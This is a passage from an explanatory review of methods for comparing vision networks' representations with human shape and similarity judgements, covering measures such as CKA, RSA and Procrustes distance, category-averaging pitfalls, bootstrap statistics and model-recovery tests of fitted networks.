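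| Measure | Average correlation with similarity in classification |
|---|---|
| Procrustes distance | 0.70 |
| CKA | 0.66 |
| RSA (with Kendall's correlation) | 0.53 |
| Linear predictivity | 0.30 |
| Canonical correlation analysis | 0.22 |

Linear predictivity fits a regression that predicts each unit of one network from all the units of the other. Canonical correlation analysis finds the weighted sums of units in the two networks that correlate most strongly, and it is unaffected by any invertible linear change to either network's representation.

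"Behaviour" in this study means the networks' classifications, and no people took part. The result therefore doesn't show that Procrustes distance is the best way to compare a network with people's shape judgements.

The measures that ignore stretching did worst at tracking the linear classifiers' answers, which is slightly odd because a linear classifier can undo a stretch. The classifiers learn from a limited number of images, so they probably depend on a network's strongest features, which would make the features' relative size matter in practice. Including untrained networks probably affected the result too. The top-ranked measures were also the best at separating trained from untrained networks, and much of their advantage may come from this coarse contrast. Bo and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't fully explore finer differences.

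Other researchers have judged measures by whether they group networks of the same family together. *Measuring the Measures* (2025) and *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* (2025) report that strict measures also do better than flexible ones by this standard. But Bo and colleagues found that architecture had little effect on how networks classified images, so a measure that separates families well may be picking up differences that don't affect recognition.

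The choice of measure can decide whether a network appears to match a brain. *Only Brains Align with Brains* compared 47 networks with scans of ten people watching short video clips. By linear predictivity, the best networks matched almost every visual area at least as well as other people's brains did, which left no room for improvement on that measure. By RSA, on the same scans, the networks showed no sign of having reached the limit.

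### Matrices and single choices

Scoring choices instead of matrices brings its own options. The simplest score is the proportion of trials on which the network and people pick the same thing. If the task has a correct answer, *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) adds a measure of whether the network fails on the same items as people:

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

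where *c*ₒᵦₛ is how often the two are both right or both wrong, and *c*ₑₓₚ is how often that would happen if their errors were unrelated. In O'Connell and colleagues' task of recognising an object from a new angle, people were right 89 per cent of the time and convolutional networks about 70. Unrelated errors would give agreement of 0.89 × 0.70 + 0.11 × 0.30, or 66 per cent. An observed agreement of 70 per cent would sound decent, but κ would be only 0.13. The measure doesn't apply to similarity judgements, which have no errors to compare.

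A network that matches people well on one task may match them poorly on another. *Evaluating alignment between humans and neural network representations in image-based learning tasks* (2023) scored networks by how well they matched people who were learning from images. These scores correlated at 0.54 with the networks' unfitted scores on the THINGS odd-one-out choices, which used the same images, and at 0.35 with scores on a separate similarity task. They did not correlate with scores on a fine-grained choice between two alternatives. *How aligned are different alignment metrics?* (2024) notes that metrics with such different results must measure different things and would produce different rankings of the networks.

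Another limitation of two-probe trials, which came up with the toy network, is that they never compare the distance AB with the distance CD. Li, Groos and Bent (2026), in *Aligned Machine*, use a task that does, in which people see two pairs of items and choose the pair whose members are more alike. The 115 participants made 25 choices each, covering 872 different comparisons of words, pictures or a mixture. The researchers counted a model as correct when its cosine similarity was higher for the pair that most people chose.

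On the picture comparisons, five networks trained on images and text agreed with the majority 58.5 to 63.5 per cent of the time; guessing would give 50 per cent. With only 100 comparisons, each figure has a margin of error of about 10 points, so the ranking of the five means little.

People didn't agree much either. On comparisons that exactly two people had answered, κ between them was 0.056, barely better than chance, and on those with three answers it was 0.077. We can learn little about pictures from these figures, because the picture comparisons received about ten answers each, so nearly all the comparisons with two or three answers must have mixed words and pictures. Li and colleagues also asked about similarity of meaning, not shape. The format would suit shapes well, but it would need more answers per comparison and pairs that people can tell apart.

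### New people and new objects

Whatever the measure, a difference between two networks' scores may be an accident of the sample. Researchers usually compute the difference for each person and test whether it is consistent across people. This supports a conclusion about other people looking at the same objects. But researchers want to draw conclusions about shape in general, not just about nine particular spikies, smoothies and cubies. The objects are therefore a sample too, and the modulation effect shows how much the score can depend on them.

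Schütt and colleagues simulated what happens when statistical tests treat the people in an experiment as a random sample but not the stimuli. They set up two models that were equally good over 1,000 stimuli, then ran simulated experiments on small random subsets. In any subset, one model will be slightly ahead by luck. The tests often favoured that model, and adding people made this worse, because the same lucky advantage was then measured more precisely. With 40 simulated people, the tests found a difference that didn't exist 60 per cent of the time, instead of the intended 5 per cent.

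Their remedy starts from the bootstrap, which draws a new sample from the data with replacement, recomputes the score, and repeats this many times to see how much the score varies. One can resample people, objects or both. (When an object appears twice in a sample, the procedure leaves out its distance from itself.) But resampling both at once counts the measurement noise three times. Schütt and colleagues correct this by combining three bootstraps:

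$$\hat\sigma^2 = 2\,(\hat\sigma^2_{\text{people}} + \hat\sigma^2_{\text{objects}}) - \hat\sigma^2_{\text{both}}$$

Suppose the choice of people contributes a variance of 1, the choice of objects 4, and noise 2, for a true total of 7. Resampling only people gives 1 + 2 = 3, resampling only objects gives 4 + 2 = 6, and resampling both gives 1 + 4 + 3 × 2 = 11. The formula recovers the true total, 2 × (3 + 6) − 11 = 7, whereas a test based on people alone would have used 3.

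Many of the experiments on shape used so few objects that their scores would vary a great deal between bootstrap samples of those objects. A bootstrap sample of nine objects, for example, contains only about six different ones on average. Recruiting more raters wouldn't reduce this variation, because it comes from the small number of objects.

### Tversky's objection to distances

So far the question has been which distance to use. The psychologist Amos Tversky doubted that any distance fits people. A distance in the mathematical sense has to obey three rules:

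- Nothing is further from itself than from something else, and everything is at distance zero from itself.
- The distance from A to B equals the distance from B to A.
- The distance from A to C is never more than the distance from A to B plus the distance from B to C.

Tversky (1977), in *Features of Similarity*, called minimality problematic, symmetry apparently false and the triangle inequality "hardly compelling" as rules for similarity. His example against the triangle inequality was that Jamaica is similar to Cuba in location and Cuba was similar to Russia in politics, but Jamaica and Russia aren't similar at all.

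Some of the evidence that similarity judgements are asymmetric comes from shapes. In each of Tversky's 16 pairs of geometric figures, one figure was more prominent because it had a better form or, if the forms were equally good, because it was more complex. Two groups of 67 people rated how similar the left figure was to the right one, with the positions reversed for one group. Average ratings were higher when people compared the less prominent figure to the more prominent one. The result was similar for block letters. When people briefly saw two different letters, they mistook them for the same letter 17.1 per cent of the time if the letter they were checking formed part of the standard (an F against a standard E), and 12.4 per cent of the time if the standard formed part of the letter they were checking.

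To explain this, Tversky treated objects as sets of features instead of points. In his contrast model, the similarity of *a* to *b* is

$$S(a,b) = \theta f(A\cap B) - \alpha f(A-B) - \beta f(B-A)$$

where *f* measures how prominent a set of features is. The three sets are the features the objects share, those only *a* has and those only *b* has. Tversky assumed that people focus on the thing they are asked about, so α is larger than β. Take strokes as the features, with θ = 1, α = 0.8 and β = 0.2. F and E share three strokes, and E has one more. The similarity of F to E is 3 − 0.2 = 2.8, while the similarity of E to F is 3 − 0.8 = 2.2. *Tversky Neural Networks* (2025) puts this formula into a form that a network can learn by ordinary training.

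How much the asymmetry matters depends on the question people answer. If they are asked how similar two shapes are to each other, neither shape is the subject, so α equals β and the asymmetry disappears. Most shape ratings and all odd-one-out choices are like this. Tversky thought symmetry holds in many contexts and is a useful approximation in many others. A symmetric distance is therefore reasonable for these shape tasks, but less safe for two-probe choices, where the target has a special role.

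### Does similarity depend on the other objects present?

Tversky also argued that similarity changes with context. He showed people a neutral face and asked which of three others was most like it. When the options were a frowning face and two smiling ones, 44 per cent chose the frowning face and 42 per cent chose a particular smiling face. When a second frowning face replaced the other smiling one, 12 per cent chose the original frowning face and 80 per cent chose the remaining smiling face.

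A fixed distance could explain part of this, because people who think the neutral face looks more like a smiling one would split their votes between the two smiling faces in the original set. But splitting votes wouldn't change the total for each expression, and the total for frowning faces fell from 44 per cent to 20 per cent.

The effect has not held up well, however. Evers and Lakens (2014), in *Revisiting Tversky's diagnosticity principle*, repeated the experiments with larger samples and a plan registered in advance. The average effect was 4.75 per cent. They also had people rank all the options, which prevents vote-splitting, and found no effect in the combined data. An earlier ranking experiment with geometric shapes, which they review, had found a small effect, with 55 per cent of trials going in the predicted direction against 50 per cent expected by chance. The evidence that context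 affects shape judgements in this way is therefore weaker than the evidence for asymmetry.

*Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment*, from April 2026, reports much larger gains from allowing for context. Its data come from people who saw a central photograph surrounded by eight others and picked the two most like it. The researchers turned each trial into odd-one-out problems, each made of the two chosen photographs and one rejected photograph, with the central photograph as the context. Their model computes the similarity of images *i* and *j* as

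$$s_{ij\mid c} = x_i^{\top} A_c\, x_j$$

where a small network produces the matrix *A*꜀ from the context image *c*. The weights on the features can therefore change from trial to trial. Given a dog, a canoe and a horse-drawn cart, the model without context pairs the two vehicles and leaves out the dog. With a deer as the context, it gives more weight to animals and leaves out the canoe, as people did.

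The table gives the percentage of odd-one-out answers that each version predicted. Guessing would give 33.

| Network | Unfitted | Fitted without context | Fitted with context |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 53.6 | 59.0 | 65.7 |
| SigLIP | 47.1 | 58.2 | 68.2 |
| ViT | 38.6 | 46.0 | 53.9 |

I don't think these gains show that people's distances change with context. By construction, the "odd" photograph is one that people found less like the central photograph than the other two were. A model with a fixed distance could therefore find it by picking the photograph furthest from the central one. The version without context can't do this because it never receives the central photograph. Part of the improvement, possibly most, may come from this extra information, and the study doesn't test the fixed-distance rule. Context may still matter, but a fair test would give both models the same photographs.

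The psychologist Robert Nosofsky took a middle position between a fixed distance and Tversky's sets of features. He argued in 1986 that distances predict human judgements very well if the weights on the dimensions can vary with the context.

### Matching the measure to the question

In the Transmitter article, Williams recommends reporting several measures, since no single number captures everything about two complex systems. This is sensible if the researcher decides in advance which measure to use to answer the main question.

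| Question | Suitable measure |
|---|---|
| Does the network put pairs of shapes in the same order of similarity as people? | Spearman's or Kendall's correlation between unfitted distances and ratings |
| Do the sizes of the differences match too? | Pearson's correlation, if equal steps in the ratings mean equal differences |
| Which of two features decides what people pick? | Two-probe choices that set the features against each other |
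| Does the network fail on the same items as people? | Error consistency (κ), in a task with right answers |
| Do two networks arrange the same images alike? | Procrustes distance or corrected CKA |
| Does the network hold the relevant information in any proportions? | A fitted transformation, tested on new objects |

Canonical correlation analysis and linear predictivity can't show whether a network's own distances follow people's judgements, because they discount the relative sizes of the features, which those distances depend on. A researcher using a rank correlation still has to choose between Euclidean distance and cosine, but computing both takes almost no extra work. If only one of them gives a good match, the match depends on how strongly the layer responds. The researcher can then test what that strength reflects by changing the contrast or size of the pictures while keeping the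 shapes the same.

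## What happens when items are grouped into categories

To build a similarity matrix, a researcher must decide whether each item is a single picture or a whole category of pictures. Fifty-four photographs make 1,431 pairs. If they fall into six categories, the researcher can compare the network and people on just the 15 pairs of categories, such as animals with tools. Agreement between the network and people is often much higher for categories than for single pictures.

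To build the smaller matrix, the researcher averages all the distances between members of one category and members of another. Two dogs and two ships have four dog–ship distances. If these are 6, 8, 7 and 9, the dog–ship entry is 7.5. Some researchers average the activations within each category first and then measure the distance between the averages, which can give a different answer. If two dogs lie at −3 and 3 on a line and two cats lie at the same two points, both categories average to 0, so the distance between the averages is 0, but the average dog–cat distance is 3.

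There are good reasons to average by category. Judgements about single pairs of pictures are noisy, and nobody can collect them for every pair in a large set. People and networks may also have seen different photographs of the same kinds of object, so only the categories match. Averaging does no harm if the question is about categories. But claims about shape usually concern particular objects, and two systems can agree about categories while disagreeing about the objects in them.

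### Agreement that comes only from the category gap

Categories can raise a score even without averaging. Take pictures of ten cups and ten shoes. They make 190 pairs, of which 90 are within a category and 100 are between categories. Suppose that both the network and people place a cup and a shoe further apart, on average, than two cups or two shoes, and that this gap is twice the standard deviation of the distances within each block. Apart from the gap, the two matrices have nothing in common. Their correlation is

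$$r = \frac{p(1-p)g^2}{p(1-p)g^2+1}$$

where *p* is the proportion of pairs that lie between categories and *g* is the gap in standard deviations. With *p* = 100/190 and *g* = 2, the correlation is about 0.50. A gap of four standard deviations would raise it to 0.80. Yet among the 45 pairs of cups, the network's distances say nothing about which cups people find alike, and the same is true of the shoes.

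The usual significance test doesn't reveal this because it shuffles the names of all 20 objects, which breaks up the two blocks. Hardly any shuffled matrix then gives a correlation as high as 0.50, so the result looks highly significant. A stricter test keeps the blocks intact by shuffling cups only among cups and shoes only among shoes. Under this test, a correlation of 0.50 is typical of chance.

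### Averaging 25 distances into one

Averaging makes the effect larger. Suppose there are several categories with five pictures each, and we compare only pictures from different categories. Each distance is the sum of two parts. The first depends on the two categories, has a variance of 1, and is the same for the network and people. The second depends on the particular pictures, has a variance of 4, and is unrelated between the network and people. The correlation between the network's and people's distances for individual pairs of pictures is then 1/(1 + 4) = 0.20.

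Each pair of categories has 5 × 5 = 25 such distances. Averaging them leaves the shared part unchanged but divides the variance of the other part by 25, from 4 to 0.16. The correlation rises to 1/(1 + 0.16) = 0.86, even though neither system has changed.

This assumes that the picture-level part varies independently from pair to pair. If it comes from odd pictures that are far from all the others, averaging removes less of it, because the 25 distances involve only ten pictures. If each picture in a pair contributes a variance of 2, averaging leaves 0.8, and the correlation rises only to 0.56.

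The rise to 0.86 may or may not be an improvement, depending on where the variance of 4 came from. The two correlations aren't enough to determine this, so the measurement has to be repeated with a second group of people. If the picture-level part of people's matrix is noise, the second group's matrix will correlate with the first at only 0.20. If it reflects how people see those pictures, the two matrices will agree closely, and averaging will have hidden a real disagreement with the network.

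The network's matrix has no such measurement noise, because a trained network normally gives the same activations each time it processes a picture. So even if all the picture-level variance in people's matrix were noise, the true correlation for single pictures would be 1/√5 ≈ 0.45, well above 0.20 but well below 0.86.

Kubilius and colleagues did some averaging of this kind in their test with nine unfamiliar objects. Each object stood for a class of 20 variants. People rated variants from all nine classes, while the networks processed one average example from each. The averaging made the human data more reliable, but the test couldn't detect disagreement between people and networks about the variants within a class.

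### Looking inside the blocks

The most direct remedy is to correlate the matrices separately within each category. Another is a partial correlation, which estimates how closely two matrices agree once a third has accounted for what it can:

$$r_{xy\cdot z} = \frac{r_{xy}-r_{xz}\,r_{yz}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{xz}^2)(1-r_{yz}^2)}}$$

Here *x* is the network's matrix, *y* is the human matrix, and *z* has a 0 for each pair from the same category and a 1 for every other pair. In the example of cups and shoes, *x* and *y* each correlate with *z* at about 0.71, the square root of 0.50, so the numerator is zero.

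The table compares that example with one in which the network and people also share half of the variance within the blocks.

| What the matrices share | All pairs | Within categories | Partial correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Category gap only | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Category gap and half the remaining variance | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

One of the two networks does not match people at all on individual objects, but a reader who saw only the first column might think the networks differ only in degree.

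Using a partial correlation to control for a matrix of zeros and ones, which marks whether two items share a category, removes only the overall gap between same-category and different-category pairs. With more than two categories, the network's representations and people's judgements may also both place dogs closer to cats than to ships, and this agreement remains after the partial correlation. Researchers can remove it by subtracting from each distance the average of its block, such as all dog-cat pairs. They must then compute the noise ceiling from the same adjusted distances, since people may agree more about categories than about the objects in them.

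The category-level score isn't wrong, but reporting it with the item-level score shows readers how much of the agreement depends on the grouping. In the brain comparisons of Dujmović and colleagues, for example, averaging over categories was one of the conditions in which a planted patch could produce results similar to those of normal vision.

### Separating shape from category

Category blocks are a particular problem for studies of shape because objects in the same category often have similar shapes. Fruits, for example, are mostly round.

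Stefania Bracci and Hans Op de Beeck designed a set of 54 greyscale photographs in which shape and category vary independently. The set has one object for every combination of six categories (minerals, animals, fruits and vegetables, musical instruments, sports equipment and tools) and nine types of shape. Sixteen people arranged the photographs on a screen by shape and by meaning. Averaging the photographs within each category would remove nearly all the information about shape, since every category contains the same nine shapes. Averaging them within each type of shape would remove nearly all the information about category for the same reason.

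Kubilius and colleagues used the set in their fourth experiment. The networks came close to the noise ceiling for shape, but the simpler models also did well, because similar shapes in this set overlap in their pixels too. Only the deep networks matched the category judgements to any real extent. GoogLeNet separated natural from man-made objects almost perfectly, although it was trained on only 23 of the 54 objects. Its training did not include explicit links between related objects, such as that a guitar and a flute are both musical instruments. The researchers speculate that it learned such links from objects that appear together in photographs.

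The correlations with category were similar for silhouettes of the objects, so the networks must have been getting category information from the outlines. The photographs therefore separate category from the general type of shape, but not from every detail of contour. For example, a carrot and a screwdriver may both be long and thin but still have recognisably different edges.

Zeman, Ritchie and colleagues (2020), in *Orthogonal Representations of Object Shape and Category in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, added a second set of 32 pictures, half of animals and half of other things, with equal numbers of elongated and compact items in each group. Although this design made shape and category independent, the matrices of people's shape and category judgements correlated at 0.48, compared with 0.006 for the 54 photographs. A network that correlated with the category judgements at 0.5,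 and had no other connection with shape, would therefore correlate with the shape judgements at about 0.24. Zeman and colleagues used partial correlations for this set to remove the overlap.

The table gives their results for the final layer of four networks, not counting the step that turns its output into probabilities.

| Network | 32 pictures, shape | 32 pictures, category | 54 photographs, shape | 54 photographs, category |
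|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaffeNet | 0.60 | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| VGG-19 | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.28 | 0.36 |
| GoogLeNet | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.31 | 0.36 |
| ResNet50 | 0.50 | 0.22 | 0.32 | 0.37 |

Shape information was present from the first layer in most cases. Category information was near or below the significance threshold through most of each network and peaked in the final layer. The networks evidently represent both, and their match with human shape judgements isn't just a by-product of grouping by category.

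It is less clear whether the networks match shape or category more closely. Kubilius and colleagues called the match with category much weaker than the match with shape, but for the same 54 photographs, Zeman and colleagues reported slightly higher correlations with category than with shape in three of the four networks. The two papers may have used different layers or a different type of correlation. Either way, the differences are too small and too variable to support a general ranking.

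Zeman and colleagues also note that correlations with category are higher when there are fewer groups. This follows from the formula for the category gap. If the gap is two standard deviations, two categories of 16 pictures produce a correlation of 0.50 between matrices that have only this gap in common. Six categories of nine produce a correlation of 0.34, because 85 per cent of the pairs are then of pictures from different categories and the gap accounts for less of the variance.

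### When category labels beat networks

Most sets of photographs don't separate shape from category. *Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Outperform Feature-Based But Not Categorical Models* (Jozwik, Kriegeskorte and colleagues, 2017) used 92 colour pictures of people, animals, natural objects and artificial objects. Sixteen people arranged them by similarity for an hour, without being told which properties to consider. Afterwards, 15 said they had arranged the pictures by category, and most said they had used shape and colour to place objects within a category.

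To find out what best predicted these arrangements, Jozwik and colleagues asked other people to describe the pictures. Some of the labels named visual features, such as "eye", "red" or "curved", and others named categories, such as "face" or "animal". Another group judged which labels applied to which pictures. The researchers then fitted weights to the labels, and to the features in each layer of AlexNet and VGG-16. They fitted the weights on 84 pictures at a time and tested them on the other eight.

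The last layer of each network predicted the arrangements better than the earlier layers and most of the models built from visual features. But category labels predicted them significantly better than any layer of either network. The only labels that failed were very specific ones, such as "great dane". VGG-16 predicted the arrangements no better than AlexNet, although it makes far fewer mistakes in naming objects.

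The category labels, like the part code for Fribbles, came from people rather than from the pictures, so the result is better evidence about what people were doing than about how good the networks are.

The study by Jozwik and colleagues also shows that an overall score depends little on shape when people sort by category first. If the four main clusters were equal in size, only about 24 per cent of the pairs would lie within a cluster, where people said they used shape. Jozwik and colleagues suspected that the category model fell just short of the noise ceiling because it lacked information about shape, so they combined it with the networks' later layers. This didn't improve the predictions, but a modest improvement within clusters would barely change a score for all pairs, and they didn't report a separate score for pairs within clusters.

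The study used a statistic that makes it harder for a crude category model to score highest. A model that records only "same category" or "different category" gives many pairs the same value. Kendall's τₐ, a version of Kendall's correlation that gives no credit for ties, limits such a model to 0.50 in the example of cups and shoes. With Spearman's correlation, the same model could reach 0.86 without any information about individual objects.

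Dujmović and colleagues placed their hierarchical pixels in these same 92 pictures. *Overfitting the Literature to One Set of Stimuli and Data* estimates that more than 35 publications are based on the pictures and the brain recordings made with them. A peculiarity of this set, such as its tight cluster of human faces, could affect all of those publications, so they are not independent evidence that networks resemble people.

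### How instructions change people's judgements

People sort by category when nobody tells them what to look for, but they can also sort in other ways. Magri and Konkle (2019), in *Comparing facets of behavioral object representation*, measured the similarity of 72 inanimate objects in three ways. Twenty-six people arranged the pictures by general similarity. Another 25 arranged them by shape and tried to ignore category and colour. In an online search task, 1,272 people looked for one object among five copies of another. People find the target faster when it looks less like the other object, so search times for all 2,556 pairs also give a dissimilarity matrix.

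Free sorting produced clusters such as foods and musical instruments, but the other two tasks did not. The table gives the correlations between the three matrices. The last column gives estimates of the correlations without noise, calculated by dividing each correlation by the geometric mean of the two tasks' reliabilities (0.73 for free sorting, 0.84 for shape sorting and 0.55 for search).

| Tasks compared | Correlation | Corrected for noise |
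|---|---|---|
| Free sorting and shape sorting | 0.29 | 0.37 |
| Shape sorting and search | 0.34 | 0.50 |
| Free sorting and search | 0.12 | 0.19 |

Noise explains only a small part of the difference between free sorting and shape sorting, so a network could match the matrix from one task perfectly and the matrix from the other rather badly. In AlexNet, every layer except the last agreed best with search times, while the last layer agreed better with both kinds of sorting.

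A score on a task that asks only about general similarity, such as the THINGS choices, may therefore reflect meaning more than shape.

In *The contribution of features, shape, and semantics to object similarity* (Pitchford, Ólafsdóttir and colleagues, 2024), people rated silhouettes for shape, pictures with distorted overall shape for internal features, and pairs of words for meaning. When other judgements were specifically about visual similarity, shape and features predicted them but meaning did not. In a deep layer of a convolutional network, shape explained some of the distance between objects beyond what features explained. The conference abstract reports this only for objects of different kinds, such as a hairbrush and a pipe, and not for two objects of the same kind, such as two bow ties. If that pattern holds up, studies that test only objects of different kinds will overstate how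 well networks represent shape.

### Coarse and fine similarity in recent networks

Some researchers now score broad and fine comparisons separately, as the Levels data allow. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) found that six vision transformers generally matched people less well on broad comparisons, which it calls coarse similarity, than on fine ones.

Agreement with people on coarse similarity and agreement on fine similarity also related differently to how well people could locate a network's features. Colin and colleagues showed people examples of what activates a feature and asked them to click where it would occur in a new picture. People did better with networks that more closely matched human coarse similarity on the THINGS data (a correlation of 0.84 across six networks), but their success had no clear relation to agreement on fine similarity.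 Six networks is a very small sample, and the correlation for coarse similarity on the Levels data, 0.71, wasn't significant. Still, the results suggest that neither kind of agreement should be used as a substitute for the other.

Training on broad categories can considerably raise a network's coarse agreement with human similarity judgements. Mehta and Bonner (2026), in *Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models*, trained networks to sort ImageNet photographs into as few as two classes instead of the usual 1,000. To make the classes, they took an existing network's representations of all the photographs and found the directions along which these varied most. They split the photographs at the median of the first direction, then at the median of the second, and so on, so three splits gave eight classes.

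Networks trained on eight classes matched the THINGS similarity matrix better than networks trained on 1,000 classes and every other network in the comparison, including much larger ones trained on far more data. Their matrices had clear blocks for broad groups such as animals, food and vehicles, much like the human matrix, while training on 1,000 classes produced a more diffuse pattern. Classes based on the pixels alone didn't help, so the choice of categories mattered as well as their number.

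Mehta and Bonner also scored each of the 1,854 objects separately, and the eight-class network did better on 82 per cent of them. Each score used an object's distances to all the other objects. For each of the 205 living things, only 204 of the 1,853 distances, or 11 per cent, are to other living things. A network could therefore do better on nearly every living thing just by placing the whole group correctly relative to food, tools and vehicles, without capturing the finer similarities among them. Correlating only the distances within each group would properly test fine similarity.

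Muttenthaler and colleagues' student networks improved most on broad comparisons, and the best score within categories didn't improve. These results suggest that this test could come out differently.

### Averaging over people

Researchers also average over people, which again could remove either noise or real differences. Suppose half of a group judges shapes only by how elongated they are, and the other half only by how curved they are. If the two sets of distances are uncorrelated and have equal variance, the group average weights them equally. A network that also weighted them equally would correlate with the average at 1 but with each person at only 0.71, because each person uses only one of the two properties. A noise ceiling based on differences between people would also count this stable division as noise, unless the researcher tested the same people again.

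Data on individuals suggest that people do differ in which images they see as similar. In *Alignment of Visual Brain Encoding Models with Individual Perceptual Similarity Judgments*, Chong, Chen and colleagues (2026) used data from eight people who had each arranged the same 100 photographs by similarity. They started with DreamSim, a model trained on similarity judgements pooled over many people. Its distances between photographs correlated with each person's at 0.25 on average. They then fitted a separate set of feature weights to each person's arrangement of 80 photographs and tested it on the other 20. The average correlation rose to 0.31, and the fit improved for all eight people. The fitted models also reproduced much of the pattern of who agreed with whom, which a single model for everyone can't do.

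*The shape of individual differences in judgment* (Higashi, 2026) examines how people's judgments differ, using data from about 20,000 people. In one data set, 1,682 people each arranged 20 faces by similarity. The group's average distances predicted a person's remaining arrangements with a correlation of 0.295. A model that let each person weight shared dimensions differently raised the correlation to 0.338. A more flexible model, which could also mix or reverse dimensions, did no better.

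The pattern was different for ratings of artworks. Most people preferred one end of a dimension that runs from abstract to figurative, but 28 per cent preferred the other end, so the group average was the opposite of their own preference. This proportion was much smaller when other people rated the same works, so it depends on who takes part.

Reversing a dimension can't affect similarity judgements, because it leaves the distances along that dimension unchanged. Someone who likes abstract paintings and someone who dislikes them may still agree on how similar two paintings are. Researchers studying shape similarity should therefore look for differences in how much weight people give to each property. They can detect these differences by scoring a network against each person separately and comparing the result with how consistently that person repeats their own judgements.

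## Whether fitting a network to human choices still tests it

Fitting a network to human judgements nearly always raises its score. Researchers who favour fitting think the network already had the right features and that the new weights adjust how much each one counts. Critics reply that a flexible enough transformation can make very different networks match human judgements, so the score no longer shows which network is most like people.

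Testing on new pictures doesn't settle the dispute, because pictures from the same collection can share a confound. If most of the long things in the collection are wooden, fitting could give a large weight to the network's feature for wood grain. The network could then predict many of the choices people made based on elongation, even if it had no feature for elongation.

### Putting a known network in people's place

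Nobody knows exactly how people represent objects, so researchers can't directly check whether the network that best predicts people's choices also represents objects most like people do. In *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, Avitan and Golan (2025) used model recovery to test this indirectly. They generated artificial choices from a known network, analysed them as if they came from people, and checked whether the analysis identified that network. They used 20 networks, including VGG-19, DINOv2 and several trained to match images to text.

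1. They fitted a full matrix of weights for each network's last layer to 4.5 million of the THINGS odd-one-out choices.
2. They adjusted each fitted network so that its answers varied as much as people's do.
3. They picked one network as the source and drew artificial answers from it for random new triplets.
4. They refitted all 20 networks to these answers, including the source, which had to learn its weights again from scratch.
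5. They tested every network on triplets of objects left out of the refitting. If the method works, the source should predict best.

The second step makes each network's answers vary about as much as people's. About 30 people had answered the same 1,000 triplets, and one person's answer matched the most common answer among the others 67.8 per cent of the time. Avitan and Golan divided each network's similarities by a constant, the temperature, before applying the softmax rule. A higher temperature makes the answers more varied, as smaller weights do. They chose each network's temperature so that its most likely answers had an average probability of 67.8 per cent.

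For each of 18 training-set sizes, they ran 600 simulations, 30 per source. With a few thousand training trials, the true source ranked first less than 20 per cent of the time, compared with 5 per cent by chance. With 100,000 trials, it still ranked first less than half the time. This rate levelled off below 80 per cent, even with 4.2 million trials.

Chance differences in the test answers can't explain the failures at the largest size, because each test used about 525,000 triplets. Such mistakes can also happen without noise. In *System Identification of Neural Systems*, Han, Poggio and Cheung (2023) used known networks in place of a brain and took their exact activations as the data. Linear regression usually picked the right architecture out of six, but it failed for several layers. For example, it mistook ResNet18 for a network with recurrent connections, which ResNet18 doesn't have.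 CKA, which involves no fitting, ranked the right architecture first for every target tested, though sometimes by a small margin.

### What a win is worth

The mistakes in Avitan and Golan's simulations were spread unevenly. One network, a ResNet-50 version of CLIP, often ranked first on data generated by other networks. Four of the 20 networks ranked below second on average when predicting their own data.

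The method can find the true source in most simulations and still be unreliable when one particular network wins. Suppose one of 20 networks always wins on its own data and also wins 10 per cent of the time on data from each of the other 19, and the method makes no other mistakes. It then finds the true source in 90.5 per cent of simulations. But in every 20 simulations, one per source, that network wins 2.9 times on average, and only one of those wins is correct. A researcher who saw it win and concluded that it was the source would be right about a third of the time.

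A win can mislead even when it is used only to draw a broad conclusion, such as that people resemble networks trained with captions. Avitan and Golan tested this after adding ten more networks, most of them trained on images and text. The true source then won about 70 per cent of the time. The winner had the same type of training as the source (with labels, without labels or with text) in 73.7 per cent of simulations. It had the same type of architecture in 70.3 per cent, which is poor for a choice between two types, convolutional and transformer.

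### Why the wrong network wins

Recovery might be poor because a full matrix has far more weights for a large layer than for a small one, which could let large layers fit any data better. To test this, Avitan and Golan reduced every network to its 500 strongest components, giving each network 250,000 weights, but recovery didn't improve.

They then measured how much fitting changed each network's geometry, as one minus the correlation between its dissimilarity matrices before and after fitting. Before fitting, the matrices of different networks typically correlated at 0.2 to 0.5. Fitting moved all the networks towards human judgements and therefore towards one another. The CLIP network that won too often changed least, by 0.17, and Inception-ResNet-v2 changed most, by 0.62.

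A regression on 11,400 comparisons between a source and a rival linked these shifts to the mistakes. Sources that had shifted further had a smaller lead over their rivals, or a larger deficit, and sources did better against rivals that had shifted further. This is probably because every source had been fitted to the same human choices, so all the artificial data resembled human data. A network whose geometry was already close to people's started closer to all of these data, while for a network like Inception-ResNet-v2, the fitting had to recover a large transformation to match the network's own answers.

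The regression also pointed to effective dimensionality, which measures how many directions in a representation carry much of the variation:

$$\text{ED} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

Here *λᵢ* is the variance along the *i*th principal direction. Four directions with equal variance give a value of 4, while variances of 7, 1, 1 and 1 give 1.9. Sources with a higher value after fitting were harder to recover, perhaps because there is more structure to relearn from the same number of choices. The evidence for dimensionality as a cause is weaker than the evidence for the shifts. With a different measure of dimensionality, Avitan and Golan still found an effect of the shifts but no significant effect of dimensionality. Both findings rest on only 20 networks.

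### Accuracy against identification

If fitting causes the confusion, researchers could fit less. Avitan and Golan compared four levels of flexibility: no fitting, one weight per unit (a diagonal matrix), a thin matrix that mixes the units into a few new features, and a full matrix. The table shows the average score of the 20 networks on the real human choices at each level. The second column shows the number of weights for a layer of 1,024 units.

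| Transformation | Weights | Average accuracy (%) | Gap between best and worst network (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 43.2 | 16.8 |
| Diagonal | 1,024 | 49.4 | 15.9 |
| Thin, 30 new features | 30,720 | 55.7 | 8.2 |
| Full | 1,048,576 | 55.5 | 8.9 |

Fitting raised the average by 12 points and roughly halved the gap between the best network and the worst. A large vision transformer trained on labels led the CLIP network by 5.9 points without fitting, but CLIP led by 0.3 points with a full matrix. When Avitan and Golan repeated the recovery simulations at each level, they found that more flexible fitting predicted choices better but identified the source less well.

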